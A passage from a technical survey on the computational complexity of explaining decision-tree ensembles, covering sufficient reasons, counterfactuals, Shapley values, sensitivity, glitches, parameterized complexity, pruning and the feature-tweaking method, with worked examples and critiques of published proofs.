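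The set of features that fixes the output may contain formula variables as well as switches. For example, the eight clauses on p, q and r contradict each other only if all eight are present, so fixing the output through switches alone takes eight features. But p, q and r are all 1 in the starting input, which makes the clause (not p or not q or not r) false, so four features are enough if they are these three variables and that clause's switch.

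The repair by Bassan and colleagues also has a problem. They use a DNF formula with one distinguished term, in which all other terms have bounded length, and ask whether a few literals of the distinguished term guarantee that the formula is true. To keep other variables out of the fixing set, they claim to eliminate those variables in polynomial time without changing which literals suffice. But any DNF formula D with three literals per term can be enlarged by adding the distinguished term "g and h", where g and h are new variables. Setting g = 1 then guarantees the enlarged formula exactly when D is true on every input. After the elimination only g and h would remain, so trying four cases would settle whether D is always true. That would solve a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time, so the elimination step can't be correct as stated unless P equals NP. Their argument limits how many terms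 the elimination has to combine, but the limit fails because each added term can bring in further variables.

The theorem still holds, because a different reduction avoids the elimination. It starts from a standard Σ₂^P-complete problem. The input is a DNF formula with three literals per term over two groups of variables, a₁, …, a_r and b₁, …, b_s, and the question is whether some setting of the a-variables makes the formula true for every setting of the b-variables.

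- Each a_i becomes two features, u_i and v_i, both 1 in the starting input. A term that needs a_i to be true tests for u_i = 1, and a term that needs it to be false tests for v_i = 1.
- Each of the M terms becomes a tree that adds 1 if the term is true and 0 otherwise.
- Each pair u_i, v_i gets a tree that adds −M if both features are 0, and 0 otherwise.
- A single leaf adds −½.

The total is above zero exactly when at least one term is true and no pair is entirely 0. Choosing b-values that make one term true ensures that the starting input's output is yes. A fixing set must hold at least one feature from every pair, since otherwise both features in some pair could drop to 0. With d = r, it therefore holds exactly one feature per pair and no b-variables. Holding u_i means "a_i is true", and holding v_i means "a_i is false". If all the unheld u and v features drop to 0, the terms compute the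 original formula, and raising any of these features back to 1 cannot make a true term false. So a fixing set of size r exists exactly when the wanted setting of the a-variables exists. Repeating trees and adding constant ones turns the weighted sum into a majority vote.

### Counting completions and Shapley values

A set of features that does not fix the output may still keep it on most completions, which are the ways of filling in the features outside the set. In the example at 0000, holding d keeps the output on seven of eight completions, while holding both c and d keeps it on only three of four. Holding an extra feature can therefore lower the share of completions that keep the output, but if a set already fixes the output, adding features leaves it fixed.

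For one tree, a program computes the share by adding up the completions that reach each leaf. In an ensemble, the paths of different trees overlap, and Bassan and colleagues prove that the count is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem. With clause trees and no held features, the number of yes-inputs equals the number of solutions of the formula, which is ten out of sixteen for the three-clause formula. Bassan and colleagues' proof instead uses the problem of counting the solutions of DNF formulas, which Leslie Valiant proved #P-hard in 1979. Finding one solution of a DNF formula is trivial because only one term has to be true, so counting can be hard on ensembles where finding a yes-input is easy.

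With 10,000 random completions, sampling estimates the share to within 1.4 percentage points with a probability of at least 95%, for any ensemble. But this estimate does not settle whether a set fixes the output, because if only one of 2^50 completions changes the output, the sample will almost certainly miss it.

Shapley values divide the credit for an output among the features. Let v(S) be the average output, with yes as 1 and no as 0, when the features in S keep their values and the others are random. The Shapley value of feature i is

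φ_i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. It is the average effect of fixing feature i when the features become fixed one after another in random order.

The Shapley values always add up to f(x) − v(∅), the output at x minus the average output. If all completions are equally likely, this gives

number of yes-inputs = 2^n · (f(x) − Σ φ_i).

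The n Shapley values can therefore be used to count the yes-inputs, so computing them is #P-hard for ensembles. At 0000 in the example, a and b each get −19/192, c gets 5/192 and d gets −3/192. These sum to −3/16, and 16 × 3/16 gives the number of yes-inputs, which is three. Both c and d get non-zero values, although neither belongs to a minimal sufficient reason at 0000.

The theorem concerns attributions for the final class, and the hardness comes from the threshold that turns the total into a yes or a no. A program can compute Shapley values for the raw total of a boosted-tree model in polynomial time. Because the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values, the program can treat each tree separately and add the results.

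| Question | One tree | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Does a given set fix the output? | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there no flipping input within d changes? | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is a given set a minimal sufficient reason? | polynomial | D^P-complete |
| Is there a fixing set with at most d features? | NP-complete | Σ₂^P-complete |
| How many completions keep the output? | polynomial | #P-complete |
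| What are the Shapley values of the class? | polynomial | #P-hard |

Audemard and colleagues found the same contrast in 2021 for nine queries. All nine are tractable for single trees, but none is tractable for random forests or boosted trees unless P equals NP. One of the queries is whether the output is monotone in a feature, for instance whether a higher income can ever turn a granted loan into a refused one.

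### Flipping sets and fixing sets as hitting sets

A set of features is a flipping set if changing only features in it can change the output. A set fixes the output if and only if it shares a feature with every flipping set, because otherwise the output could change while the features in the set stay the same. The fixing sets are therefore the hitting sets of the flipping sets.

A flipping set must share a feature with every fixing set, because changing only features outside a fixing set cannot flip the output. Conversely, if a set F shares a feature with every fixing set, the features outside F cannot form a fixing set, so some flipping input changes only features in F. The minimal fixing sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal flipping sets, and vice versa. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) traces this duality to a 2020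 paper by Ignatiev and others.

The yes-inputs of the three-tree example are 1100, 1101 and 1111, which makes the duality easy to verify.

| Input | Output | Minimal flipping sets | Minimal fixing sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | no | {a, b} | {a}, {b} |
| 0110 | no | {a, c}, {a, d} | {a}, {c, d} |
| 1111 | yes | {a}, {b}, {d} | {a, b, d} |

At 0110, any set that shares a feature with both {a, c} and {a, d} must contain either a or both c and d, so the two minimal fixing sets are {a} and {c, d}. At 1111, changing c alone does not change the output, because it adds a vote from Tree 2 and removes one from Tree 3.

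Fixing sets that share no feature also give a lower bound on the distance to a flipping input. At 0110, every flipping input must change a and at least one of c and d, so the distance is at least two.

The duality also helps explain why a smallest fixing set is hard to find even for one tree. Each leaf with the other output gives one flipping set, so a program can list all the relevant flipping sets quickly. It must then find a smallest set that shares a feature with each of them, which is the NP-complete minimum hitting set problem. For an ensemble, listing the flipping sets is also difficult. There can also be very many minimal fixing sets, since m separate flipping pairs produce 2^m of them, one for each way of choosing a feature from every pair.

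### Counterfactuals that guarantee the new output

A flipping set shows that the output can change, but not what has to stay the same for the change to work. In the example, the output at 1110 is no, and changing d to 1 makes it yes. Also changing a or b makes it no again.

In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) formulate nine axioms for counterfactual explanations and prove which combinations are impossible. One impossible combination requires that every input have an explanation, that explanations mention only changed values, and that every input with those values get an output different from the original. The theorem covers all classifiers with finitely many feature values, and the three-tree example illustrates it. In that example, a yes requires a = 1 and b = 1. Input 1110 already has both values, so an explanation that mentions only changes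 must omit them and cannot guarantee a yes. Amgoud and Cooper find that almost all existing methods guarantee only that the output changes if all unmentioned features stay the same.

Ignatiev and colleagues allow an explanation to list features that must stay the same. They take a flipping input, compute a minimal sufficient reason for its new output, and divide the features in that reason into those that changed and those that were kept. From 1110, the flipping input 1111 has the minimal sufficient reason {a, b, d}, so the explanation is "set d to 1 and keep a and b at 1", and c can take either value. For tree ensembles, existing programs for finding flipping inputs and sufficient reasons can therefore produce counterfactuals with a guarantee, but this requires solving both hard problems. The philosophical account of counterfactuals calls for listing every closest flipping input, which takes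 more computation because there may be exponentially many.

### Sensitivity to chosen features

For a given input, two evaluations show whether changing one Boolean feature changes the output. But auditors often want to know whether a protected attribute such as sex can change the output for at least one person. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) call an ensemble sensitive to a set of features if it gives different outputs for some pair of inputs that differ only in those features. They prove that deciding this is NP-complete even for one feature.

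Their reduction adds a variable w to a 3-SAT formula, along with a clause that is true only when w = 1. The clauses become the same trees as in the 3-SAT reduction, with rescaled leaf values, so the output is yes exactly when all clauses are true. The output is always no when w = 0, so changing w can change the output exactly when the other features satisfy the original formula. The search is hard because it has to find values for all the features that do not change. Adding features that have no effect extends the result to every fixed number of chosen features, and a modified proof covers the case in which all features may change.

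The trees in this proof have depth 3, and Ahmad and colleagues left open whether depth 2 is enough for hardness. It is enough for weighted sums. A proof can start from the ensemble of two-literal term trees that outputs yes exactly when at least k of m terms are true, and add a tree that tests only w and contributes −m when w = 0 and 0 when w = 1. The new ensemble always outputs no when w = 0 and matches the original when w = 1, so it is sensitive to w exactly when some input makes at least k terms true.

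A change of output matters less when both totals are close to the threshold. In a two-tree example from Ahmad and colleagues, one pair of inputs has totals close to the threshold, −1.1 and 0.7, while another has totals far from it, 10.1 and −9.9. They therefore define a second version of the problem with a margin p, in which the model's estimated probability of yes must be at least 0.5 + p for one input and at most 0.5 − p for the other. This version includes the one without a margin as a special case, so it is also NP-complete.

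### Glitches along one feature

Some changes of output are expected, such as a rejection just below a cut-off grade. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, look for outputs that change and then change back. In their example, applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 are rejected while one with 8.65 gets in. Formally, a glitch consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in one feature, with x in the middle, where the output f(x) lies above both outer outputs or below both. Its magnitude is

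min(|f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)|) / |x⁺ − x⁻|,

where the denominator is the distance along that feature. For an ensemble, f is the total before any threshold, so a glitch need not change the class. A Boolean feature can't have a glitch, because it takes only two values, but the other features may all be Boolean.

A glitch needs two thresholds on the same feature, one on each side of the middle point. A single tree can produce both the rise and the fall if it tests the feature twice on one path, for example with "grade at most 8.62" and "grade at most 8.68". Chandra and colleagues state that the thresholds lie in two different trees, which is true if no tree tests the feature twice on one path.

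Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. The proof by Chandra and colleagues gives each clause two trees. Each tree has a root that tests a numerical control feature r, with a copy of a depth-3 clause tree below it. For example, the first tree could add 1 for a true clause once r exceeds 1, and the second could subtract it once r exceeds 2. As r increases, the total would then go from 0 to the number of true clauses and back to 0.

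For the three-clause formula, the satisfying assignment 1000 gives a rise of 3. With r at 1, 1.5 and 2.1, the magnitude is 3/1.1, or about 2.7. The assignment 0000 satisfies only two clauses, and since the outer points must be more than 1 apart, its magnitude stays below 2. In general, a magnitude above m − ½ is possible exactly when an assignment satisfies all m clauses. The other features have only one threshold each, so they cannot have glitches, and the problem is therefore equally hard whether or not the feature is specified in advance.

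If a smooth model's output never changes by more than L per unit of distance, no glitch has a magnitude above L/2, because one of the outer points is at most half the total distance from the middle point. This bound does not help with tree ensembles. Their totals jump at thresholds, so no finite L exists unless the total is constant.

Glitches also occur in trained models. Chandra and colleagues trained an XGBoost model on breast-cancer data and found that, over a narrow range, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped and then rose again as the average number of concave points in the cell outlines increased. Three oncologists independently judged this anomalous.

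## How hardness depends on the number, size and overlap of trees

The hardness proofs use ensembles of many trees that share features. With only a few trees, a program can find the closest input that flips the output by trying every combination of leaves.

### Exhaustive path matching

Take an ensemble of k trees with at most m leaves each, and an input x. Exhaustive path matching works as follows.

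1. Choose one leaf from every tree.
2. Discard this leaf tuple if two of its paths give the same feature different values.
3. Add up the votes or leaf values to get the output.
4. If the output differs from that of x, count the features whose required value differs from x.
5. After trying all tuples, take the one with the lowest count and change exactly those features in x.

The result is exact, like that of the leaf-by-leaf search of a single tree, because every flipping input belongs to exactly one feasible tuple. In the three-tree example at 0000, two feasible tuples give a yes. One requires a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, which takes two changes. The other requires all four features to be 1, which takes four. The method therefore returns 1100.

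The number of tuples is at most m^k. Three trees with 16 leaves each have 16^3 = 4,096 tuples, which a computer can check almost instantly. A hundred such trees have 16^100, or about 2.6 × 10^120.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) organises the same search by merging the ensemble into a single tree. The method attaches a copy of Tree 2 to every leaf of Tree 1, then a copy of Tree 3 to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each path from the root to a leaf of the merged tree passes through one leaf of each original tree, and the majority label among those leaves becomes the label at the end of the path. For k trees with at most m leaves each, the merged tree has at most m^k leaves. It computes the same function as the ensemble, so every fast method for single trees applies to it, including the leaf-by-leaf search for a flipping input, the check that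 a set of features fixes the output, and the search for a minimal sufficient reason.

A program can also cut off any branch that contradicts an earlier test. In the example, this reduces the merged tree from 27 leaves to 12. One clash between the first two trees removes every tuple that contains that pair of leaves, so detecting clashes early saves work. With n Boolean features, there are at most 2^n feasible tuples, because each input belongs to only one tuple. A hundred trees that test 20 such features between them therefore have at most about a million feasible tuples, however many leaves they have.

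Finding a smallest fixing set is NP-complete even for one tree, so merging the trees does not make it easy. Merging does make the problem less hard when the number of trees is fixed. Bassan and colleagues first list all minimal flipping sets, which takes time on the order of m^k, and then look for a smallest set that shares a feature with each of them. The second step is an NP problem that a SAT solver can attempt, whereas the general problem for ensembles is Σ₂^P-complete.

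### Feasible tuples as cliques

We can represent the matching paths as a graph with one node for each leaf of each tree. An edge joins two nodes if they belong to different trees and their paths match. A feasible tuple is then a clique of k nodes, meaning that every two of them are joined. Leaves of the same tree are never joined, so a clique of k nodes contains one leaf from each tree.

The graph for the three-tree example has nine nodes and 21 edges. Trees 1 and 3 share no feature, so all nine pairs of their leaves match. Trees 1 and 2 have six matching pairs, and so do Trees 2 and 3. The graph contains 12 triangles, which are the 12 feasible tuples.

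Comparing paths in pairs is enough because each path constrains features one at a time. If no input could follow all the chosen paths, some binary feature would have to be 0 on one path and 1 on another, so those two paths would conflict. The same holds for thresholds on numerical features, because each path confines a feature to an interval, and if every two intervals in a set overlap, they all share a point.

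Pairwise comparison can fail for models whose leaves impose conditions on several features jointly. Suppose that a, b and c are Boolean features, and that one leaf requires a ≠ b, another b ≠ c and a third a ≠ c. Any two of these conditions can hold together, but all three cannot, because each feature has only two possible values.

The graph can also be used to check whether a set of features fixes the output, by deleting the leaves whose paths contradict the held values and then looking for a clique whose votes give the other output. The minimum change problem needs more information, because one change can satisfy several paths, so adding up the changes for each node in a clique can count the same change more than once.

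### Parameterized complexity

Parameterized complexity measures running time in terms of the problem size N and a parameter k that may be small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if some algorithm solves it in at most f(k) · N^c steps, where the exponent c does not depend on k. It is in the larger class XP if some algorithm solves it in at most N^(f(k)) steps. Both bounds are polynomial in N when k is fixed, but the exponent in the XP bound can grow with k. For N = 1,000 and k = 10, 2^k · N² is about a billion, while N^k is 10^30.

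The class W[1] lies between FPT and XP. Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of k nodes is a standard W[1]-complete problem, with k as the parameter. Most researchers believe that no W[1]-hard problem is FPT. To prove a problem W[1]-hard, one reduces a known W[1]-hard problem to it so that the new parameter depends only on the old one.

In the original version of *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2024) classified majority votes of decision trees in this way. Bassan and colleagues extended the results in 2025 to weighted votes, counting and Shapley values.

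| What is small | Minimum change | Does a given set fix the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each tree | NP-complete, even with at most five nodes per tree | coNP-complete, even with at most five nodes per tree |
| Number of trees | polynomial for each fixed number, but W[1]-hard | polynomial for each fixed number, but coW[1]-complete |
| Number of trees and leaves per tree | FPT | FPT |
| Number of changes d | polynomial for each fixed d, but W[1]-hard | does not apply |

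coW[1] is the counterpart of W[1] with yes and no answers swapped. Exhaustive path matching gives the polynomial results for a fixed number of trees. The W[1]-hardness means the number of trees probably has to stay in the exponent of the running time, as in m^k.

The last row of the table comes from a different search, which tries every way of changing at most d features without using the trees' structure. With 100 features and d = 3, it evaluates 166,751 inputs, including x itself, regardless of the number of trees. With d = 10, it evaluates about 19 trillion.

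Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the dependence on d remains even when the trees are tiny. Their ensemble has one feature for each of the n nodes of a graph. For every two nodes that are not joined, it contains n identical trees that vote no if both features are 1 and yes otherwise. It also contains one tree per node that votes yes if that node's feature is 1. The remaining trees always vote no, and there are just enough of them that a yes majority requires at least g nodes with feature 1, every two of them joined. Finding a yes-input with at most g ones therefore amounts to finding a clique of size g.

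The FPT result for a small number of small trees is limited, because bounding both the number of trees, k, and the number of leaves per tree, m, bounds the size of the whole ensemble. A binary tree with m leaves has 2m − 1 nodes, of which m − 1 test a feature, so the ensemble tests at most k(m − 1) features and all others are irrelevant. Bassan and colleagues write that a bound on the leaves allows efficient computation "even for arbitrarily large ensembles", but this cannot refer to the number of trees, because their running time of m^k grows exponentially with k.

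Ordyniak and colleagues prove a stronger version that limits only the number of leaves of the rarer kind in each tree, so a tree with two yes-leaves and fifty no-leaves counts as two. Their proof turns the ensemble into a Boolean circuit and applies a general theorem about circuits with a simple graph structure. This approach covers both smallest fixing sets and flipping inputs.

A program can also solve the minimum change problem directly. Suppose that yes-leaves are the rarer kind and that the trees contain s of them in total. The program goes through the features one by one and tries both values for each. It records only which yes-paths the chosen values have contradicted so far and the fewest changes needed to contradict exactly those paths. After the last feature, the uncontradicted yes-paths are exactly those that the input follows, so they determine every vote.

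This method takes about 2^s steps per feature, where s is the total number of yes-leaves. The three-tree example has one yes-leaf per tree, so it has at most eight records. Five trees with four yes-leaves each have at most 2^20, or about a million, records. If each yes-path in those five trees makes about 50 tests, each tree can have nearly 200 leaves, and exhaustive path matching could require checking about 3 × 10^11 tuples.

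### The multicoloured-clique reduction

The proof that the minimum change problem is W[1]-hard in the number of trees is a reduction from the multicoloured-clique problem. Given a graph whose nodes are divided into g groups, or colours, that problem is to decide whether one can choose a node from each group so that every two chosen nodes are joined by an edge. It is W[1]-hard with g as the parameter.

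Each node of the graph becomes a Boolean feature, where 1 means the node is chosen. Ordyniak and colleagues build two kinds of trees in the 2024 proof.

- For every group, a tree votes yes if exactly one feature in the group is 1.
- For every pair of groups, a tree votes yes if exactly one feature in each is 1 and an edge joins the two corresponding nodes.

As in the majority-vote version of the 3-SAT proof, the construction adds enough constant no-trees that a yes majority requires every other tree to vote yes. Those trees all vote yes exactly when the chosen nodes form a clique with one node from each group. The 2025 proof omits the trees for single groups, because the trees for pairs already enforce the same condition. This reduces the total from g² + g − 1 trees to g² − g − 1.

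Suppose a graph has three groups of vertices, {u1, u2}, {v1, v2} and {w1, w2}, and the edges u1–v1, v1–w1, u1–w2, u2–v2, v2–w2 and u2–w2. The shorter construction has three trees, one for each pair of groups, and two more trees that always output no.

| Features set to 1 | u–v tree | v–w tree | u–w tree | Yes-votes out of 5 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | no | 0 | no |
| u1, v1, w1 | yes | yes | no | 2 | no |
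| u2, v2, w2 | yes | yes | yes | 3 | yes |

The choice of u1, v1 and w1 fails because no edge joins u1 and w1. A program that starts with the edge u1–v1 and extends it to w1 detects this only when it reaches the last tree.

The number of trees depends only on the number of groups, g. A graph with three groups always produces five trees, even if each group has a million nodes. With g fixed, the size of the graph affects only the size of the trees, since the tree for a pair of groups needs one yes-leaf for every edge between them. The starting input is all zeros, and every input that flips the output changes exactly g features. The problem therefore stays W[1]-hard even if both the number of trees and the number of changes are parameters.

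### Ensembles of linear models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. For a single linear model on Boolean features, it is easy to find the closest input that flips the output. Changing a feature shifts the total by a fixed amount, so a program can sort the features by how far each change moves the total in the wanted direction, then change them in that order until the output flips.

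The problem is already hard for two linear models that vote. Bassan and colleagues prove this by a reduction from subset sum, the task of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11, the reduction can use three Boolean features x, y and z and two models.

- Model A votes yes if 3x + 5y + 8z is above 11.
- Model B votes yes if 3x + 5y + 8z is below 11.

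Bassan and colleagues count a tie as "yes", so the output is "no" only if both models vote "no". This happens only when the sum is exactly 11. The output at 000 is "yes", and the only input that flips it is 101, because 3 + 8 = 11. In general, a flipping input exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target.

Two trees with m leaves each have at most m² leaf tuples to check. Two linear models have no similarly short list of cases, since a tree that computes the same function as one linear model may need exponentially many leaves. The hardness for linear models also depends on each model turning its total into a vote before the votes are combined. If the ensemble added the raw totals instead, the sum would be a single linear model.

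The subset-sum reduction needs large numbers. If all the weights are small integers, there are only polynomially many possible pairs of running totals, so a program can go through the features one at a time and store the smallest number of changes for each pair. The theorem is therefore less of an obstacle for two models with coarsely rounded weights than for two with precise ones.

On Boolean features, a weighted sum of trees with one test each is a linear model, so the closest input that flips its output is easy to find for any number of trees. The problem becomes NP-hard once trees can make two tests, because the term trees in the earlier hardness proof make at most two each.

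*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) cites a result by Wang and co-authors that, with numerical features, the hardness largely extends to trees with one test. Each change to a numerical feature has its own distance to a threshold and its own effect on the total. Choosing changes that have enough effect within a distance limit is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete when the numbers may be large.

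### Few deep trees or many shallow ones

Bassan and colleagues advise practitioners who care about explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. The bound m^k supports this advice if the total number of leaves stays the same. The following ensembles all have 1,024 leaves.

| Trees | Leaves per tree | Leaf tuples |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8 | about 4 × 10^115 |
| 16 | 64 | about 8 × 10^28 |
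| 4 | 256 | about 4 × 10^9 |

But making trees deeper usually adds leaves. A full tree of depth h has 2^h leaves, so k such trees have 2^(hk) tuples, a number that depends only on the product of h and k. A hundred trees of depth 4 and fifty trees of depth 8 both have 2^400 tuples, although the deeper ensemble has eight times as many leaves. Halving the number of full trees therefore lowers the bound only if their depth less than doubles. With ten trees, increasing the depth from 4 to 8 raises the bound from about 10^12 to about 10^24.

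The deeper ensemble also sometimes cannot compute the same function, which a comparison of bounds does not show. This follows from Audemard and colleagues' result that some forests cannot be described by a short list of feature combinations. If a fixed number of polynomial-size trees could replace each of those forests, merging the trees would produce one tree of polynomial size, and its yes-paths would form such a list. Replacing these forests with a few trees therefore requires exponentially large trees or changes the outputs.

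The advice to use fewer trees also fails for the shallowest trees on Boolean features, since a weighted sum of a thousand one-test trees is easy to analyse. It is most useful to someone choosing between a handful of trees and a hundred when both are accurate enough. Exhaustive path matching is slow but possible with four trees of 256 leaves. Going from a hundred trees to fifty doesn't make this method feasible, because fifty is still far too many.

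### Trees that do not overlap

If no two trees share a feature, the closest input that flips the output is easy to find, even though all m^k leaf tuples are feasible. Changes made for one tree cannot affect another, so the numbers of changes needed for separate trees add up. For a majority vote, a program computes the fewest changes that make each tree vote for the other output, sorts these numbers, and adds the smallest ones until it has a majority. For example, if five trees need 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4 changes, getting three votes takes 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 changes.

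Calzavara and colleagues generalise this idea to numerical features. Their attacker can change an input by at most a distance r, such as the sum of the changes, the Euclidean distance or the largest single change. An ensemble is large-spread if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2r apart. The attacker can move a feature only within an interval of length 2r, which cannot contain thresholds from two trees. For a given input, changing a feature can therefore affect at most one tree, though it may be a different tree for another input.

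Their example has three trees that test one feature at the thresholds 10, 12 and 17. The input has the value 11 and r is 2, so the attacker can reach any value from 9 to 13. Lowering the value to 10 makes the first tree vote wrongly, and raising it above 12 makes the second vote wrongly. No single value does both, so at least two of the three trees always vote correctly and the ensemble withstands the attack. A program that checked the trees separately would find two vulnerable trees and could wrongly conclude that the ensemble is vulnerable. This problem cannot arise between the second and third trees, because their thresholds are 5 apart and the attacker's range is only 2r = 4 wide.

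In a large-spread ensemble, attacks on different trees use different features, so an attacker can combine them without conflict. For each tree, the checking program finds the attack that changes the input least. It then sorts these attacks by the size of the change and combines the smallest ones. Calzavara and colleagues give a running time of O(N + k log k) for k trees with N nodes in total.

These results assume a majority vote, which matters for numerical features. If the trees had different weights, choosing which ones to attack would again be a knapsack problem for distances such as the sum of changes. Weights don't cause this difficulty for Boolean features, because the number of changes is a small whole number. A program can compute the best total vote for each number of changes, adding one tree at a time.

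Large spread severely restricts ensembles with Boolean features. All tests of a Boolean feature amount to the same threshold, so no two trees in a large-spread ensemble can test the same one. With 20 features and five tested per tree, the ensemble can have at most four trees. Several trees can test the same numerical feature, up to 50 if it ranges from 0 to 1 and r is 0.01.

Calzavara and colleagues train an ordinary ensemble, then prune it until it is large-spread. In their 2023 experiments on four public datasets, checking these ensembles took seconds on standard hardware. The pruned ensembles were more robust to attacks than ordinary ones but less accurate on unaltered inputs. They call this loss of accuracy acceptable, though that may not be true for other tasks. The results are for numerical features with a small r and may not carry over to Boolean features.

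Finding the largest large-spread subset of a trained ensemble is NP-hard. Given any graph, one can build a tree for each node that tests one feature for each edge at that node. Two trees then share a feature exactly when an edge joins their nodes, so the largest subset of trees without shared features corresponds to the largest set of nodes with no edges between them. Finding that set is the independent-set problem, which is NP-hard. A training program would ideally keep as many trees as possible, but it can settle for any large-spread subset that is accurate enough.

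This pruning can change the model's outputs. In the three-tree example, Tree 2 shares b with Tree 1 and c with Tree 3, so the largest subset without overlap is Trees 1 and 3. If a yes still needs more than half of the votes, both trees must now vote yes, which requires all four features to be 1. The inputs 1100 and 1101 change from yes to no, and the distance from 0000 to the nearest flipping input grows from two to four. The check is fast and correct for the pruned model, but its answer does not apply to the original.

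### Pruning that preserves every output

*Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) removes trees from a boosted ensemble only if the output stays the same on every possible input. Flipping inputs, distances and fixing sets therefore stay the same too, while the number of trees in the bound m^k falls. The method keeps a list of inputs and looks for a small set of trees that reproduces the ensemble's outputs on that list. It then searches all possible inputs for one on which the two ensembles give different outputs. If it finds one, it adds it to the list and prunes again. It stops when it proves that no such input exists.

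Finding the smallest such ensemble is NP-hard, which follows from the clause trees that encode 3-SAT. For a formula with at least two different clauses, each on three different variables, the clause trees' totals are whole numbers, so adding a single-leaf tree with the value −½ leaves every output unchanged.

If the formula has no solution, the ensemble always outputs no, and the single leaf can replace all the trees. If the formula has a solution, one tree is not enough, because the single leaf never outputs yes and each clause tree outputs yes on some inputs that make another clause false. A fast method for finding the smallest equivalent ensemble would therefore also decide 3-SAT.

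Even checking a proposed pruning is hard in general, because it requires proving that two ensembles agree on all 2^n inputs. But unlike a search for flipping inputs, one pruning helps with every later question about the model. If an owner has to explain thousands of decisions, each search after the pruning involves fewer trees.

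## Methods that try one path at a time

A forest of a hundred trees has far too many leaf tuples to list, but its individual paths are easy to list because each leaf has only one. Feature tweaking takes one path that leads to the wanted output in one tree, changes the input until it follows that path, and checks whether the whole ensemble then gives the wanted output. Tolomei, Haines and colleagues introduced the method in *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking* (2017) to advise advertisers on improving their ads. The method is fast, and every input it returns flips the output. But that input may be further from the original than necessary, and sometimes the method finds nothing even though a flipping input exists.

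### The algorithm

Suppose the ensemble takes a majority vote, its output for x is no, and the wanted output is yes.

1. Take each tree that votes no on x.
2. In that tree, take each path that ends in a yes-leaf.
3. Make a copy of x and change the features that the path requires to be different, so that the copy follows the path.
4. Run the whole ensemble on the copy.
5. If the output is yes, compute the cost of the changes, and keep the copy if it is the cheapest so far.

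The tree that supplied the path will always vote yes on the copy. The same changes can also switch other trees' votes to yes or to no, so step 4 is needed.

For numerical features, the method also needs a tolerance ε. If a path requires a feature to be above a threshold θ, the method sets it to θ + ε, and if the path requires it to be at most θ, to θ − ε. Tolomei and colleagues standardise the features first, so ε is measured in standard deviations. Taken literally, their formula also moves features that already meet the path's conditions. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse*, use a version without ε that moves each feature to the nearest value the leaf allows, which leaves features that already meet the conditions unchanged.

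Boolean features need no tolerance, because each test on the path requires a 0 or a 1 and the method sets the feature to that value. In the three-tree example, all trees vote no on the input 0000, and each has one yes-path.

| Path | Candidate | Trees voting yes | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1: a = 1, b = 1 | 1100 | 1 and 2 | yes |
| Tree 2: b = 1, c = 0 | 0100 | 2 | no |
| Tree 3: c = 1, d = 1 | 0011 | 3 | no |

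The method returns 1100, the closest flipping input. It succeeds because setting b to 1 for Tree 1 also flips Tree 2's vote, since c is already 0.

### Cost on a trained forest

Each yes-leaf gives at most one candidate, and each candidate takes one run of the ensemble. With L leaves in total, K trees and a depth of at most h, the search makes at most L × K × h tests, which is polynomial in the size of the model.

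Tolomei and colleagues give a much higher bound because they express it in terms of the number of features instead of leaves. A tree of depth n can have 2^n leaves, so they put the worst case at K · 2^n paths and call it exponential. The bound is correct, but storing a tree with 2^n leaves already takes exponential memory.

The bound is loose for the paper's own forest, which had 1,000 trees of depth at most 16 over 45 features and was trained on 1,200 ads.

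| Basis of the count | Largest possible number of candidates |
|---|---|
| 45 features | 1,000 × 2^45, about 3.5 × 10^16 |
| Depth 16 | 1,000 × 2^16, about 66 million |
| 1,200 training ads | 1,000 × 1,200 = 1.2 million |

The last row holds because standard learners do not create leaves that no training example reaches. One run of the ensemble makes at most 16,000 tests, so the whole search makes at most about 1.9 × 10^10 tests, which take an ordinary processor seconds or minutes. Exhaustive path matching on the same forest could have to check 1,200^1,000 leaf tuples, or about 10^3,079.

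In 2019, Tolomei and Silvestri extended the method to more than two classes in *Generating Actionable Interpretations from Ensembles of Decision Trees*. They tested it on images of handwritten digits, with the 784 pixels as features. For their 100 trees, the bound in terms of the number of features is about 10^238 candidates, but the actual number was about 350,000.

They also sped up the search by listing all candidates once, right after training, and storing them in an index that finds the nearest one quickly. This was about ten times as fast as comparing the input with every candidate. However, a path doesn't restrict the features it doesn't test. The 2017 method leaves those features as they are in x, but a candidate stored in advance can't depend on x, so it needs some fixed value for them.

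Storing the candidates saves time but can make the answer worse. Suppose the stored candidates for the three-tree example use 0 for every untested feature. Only 1100 gets a yes, so it is the only candidate on the list, and it is four changes away from the input 0011. The 2017 method starts from 0011, sets a and b to 1 for Tree 1, and reaches 1111 with two changes.

### The claim that the restricted problem is NP-hard

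Although their algorithm needs little computation, Tolomei and colleagues state that the problem it solves is NP-hard. They argue that Cui and colleagues proved a similar problem NP-hard, and that their own problem must be NP-hard too because ε only adds a constraint on how features may change. Tolomei and Silvestri repeat the argument in 2019.

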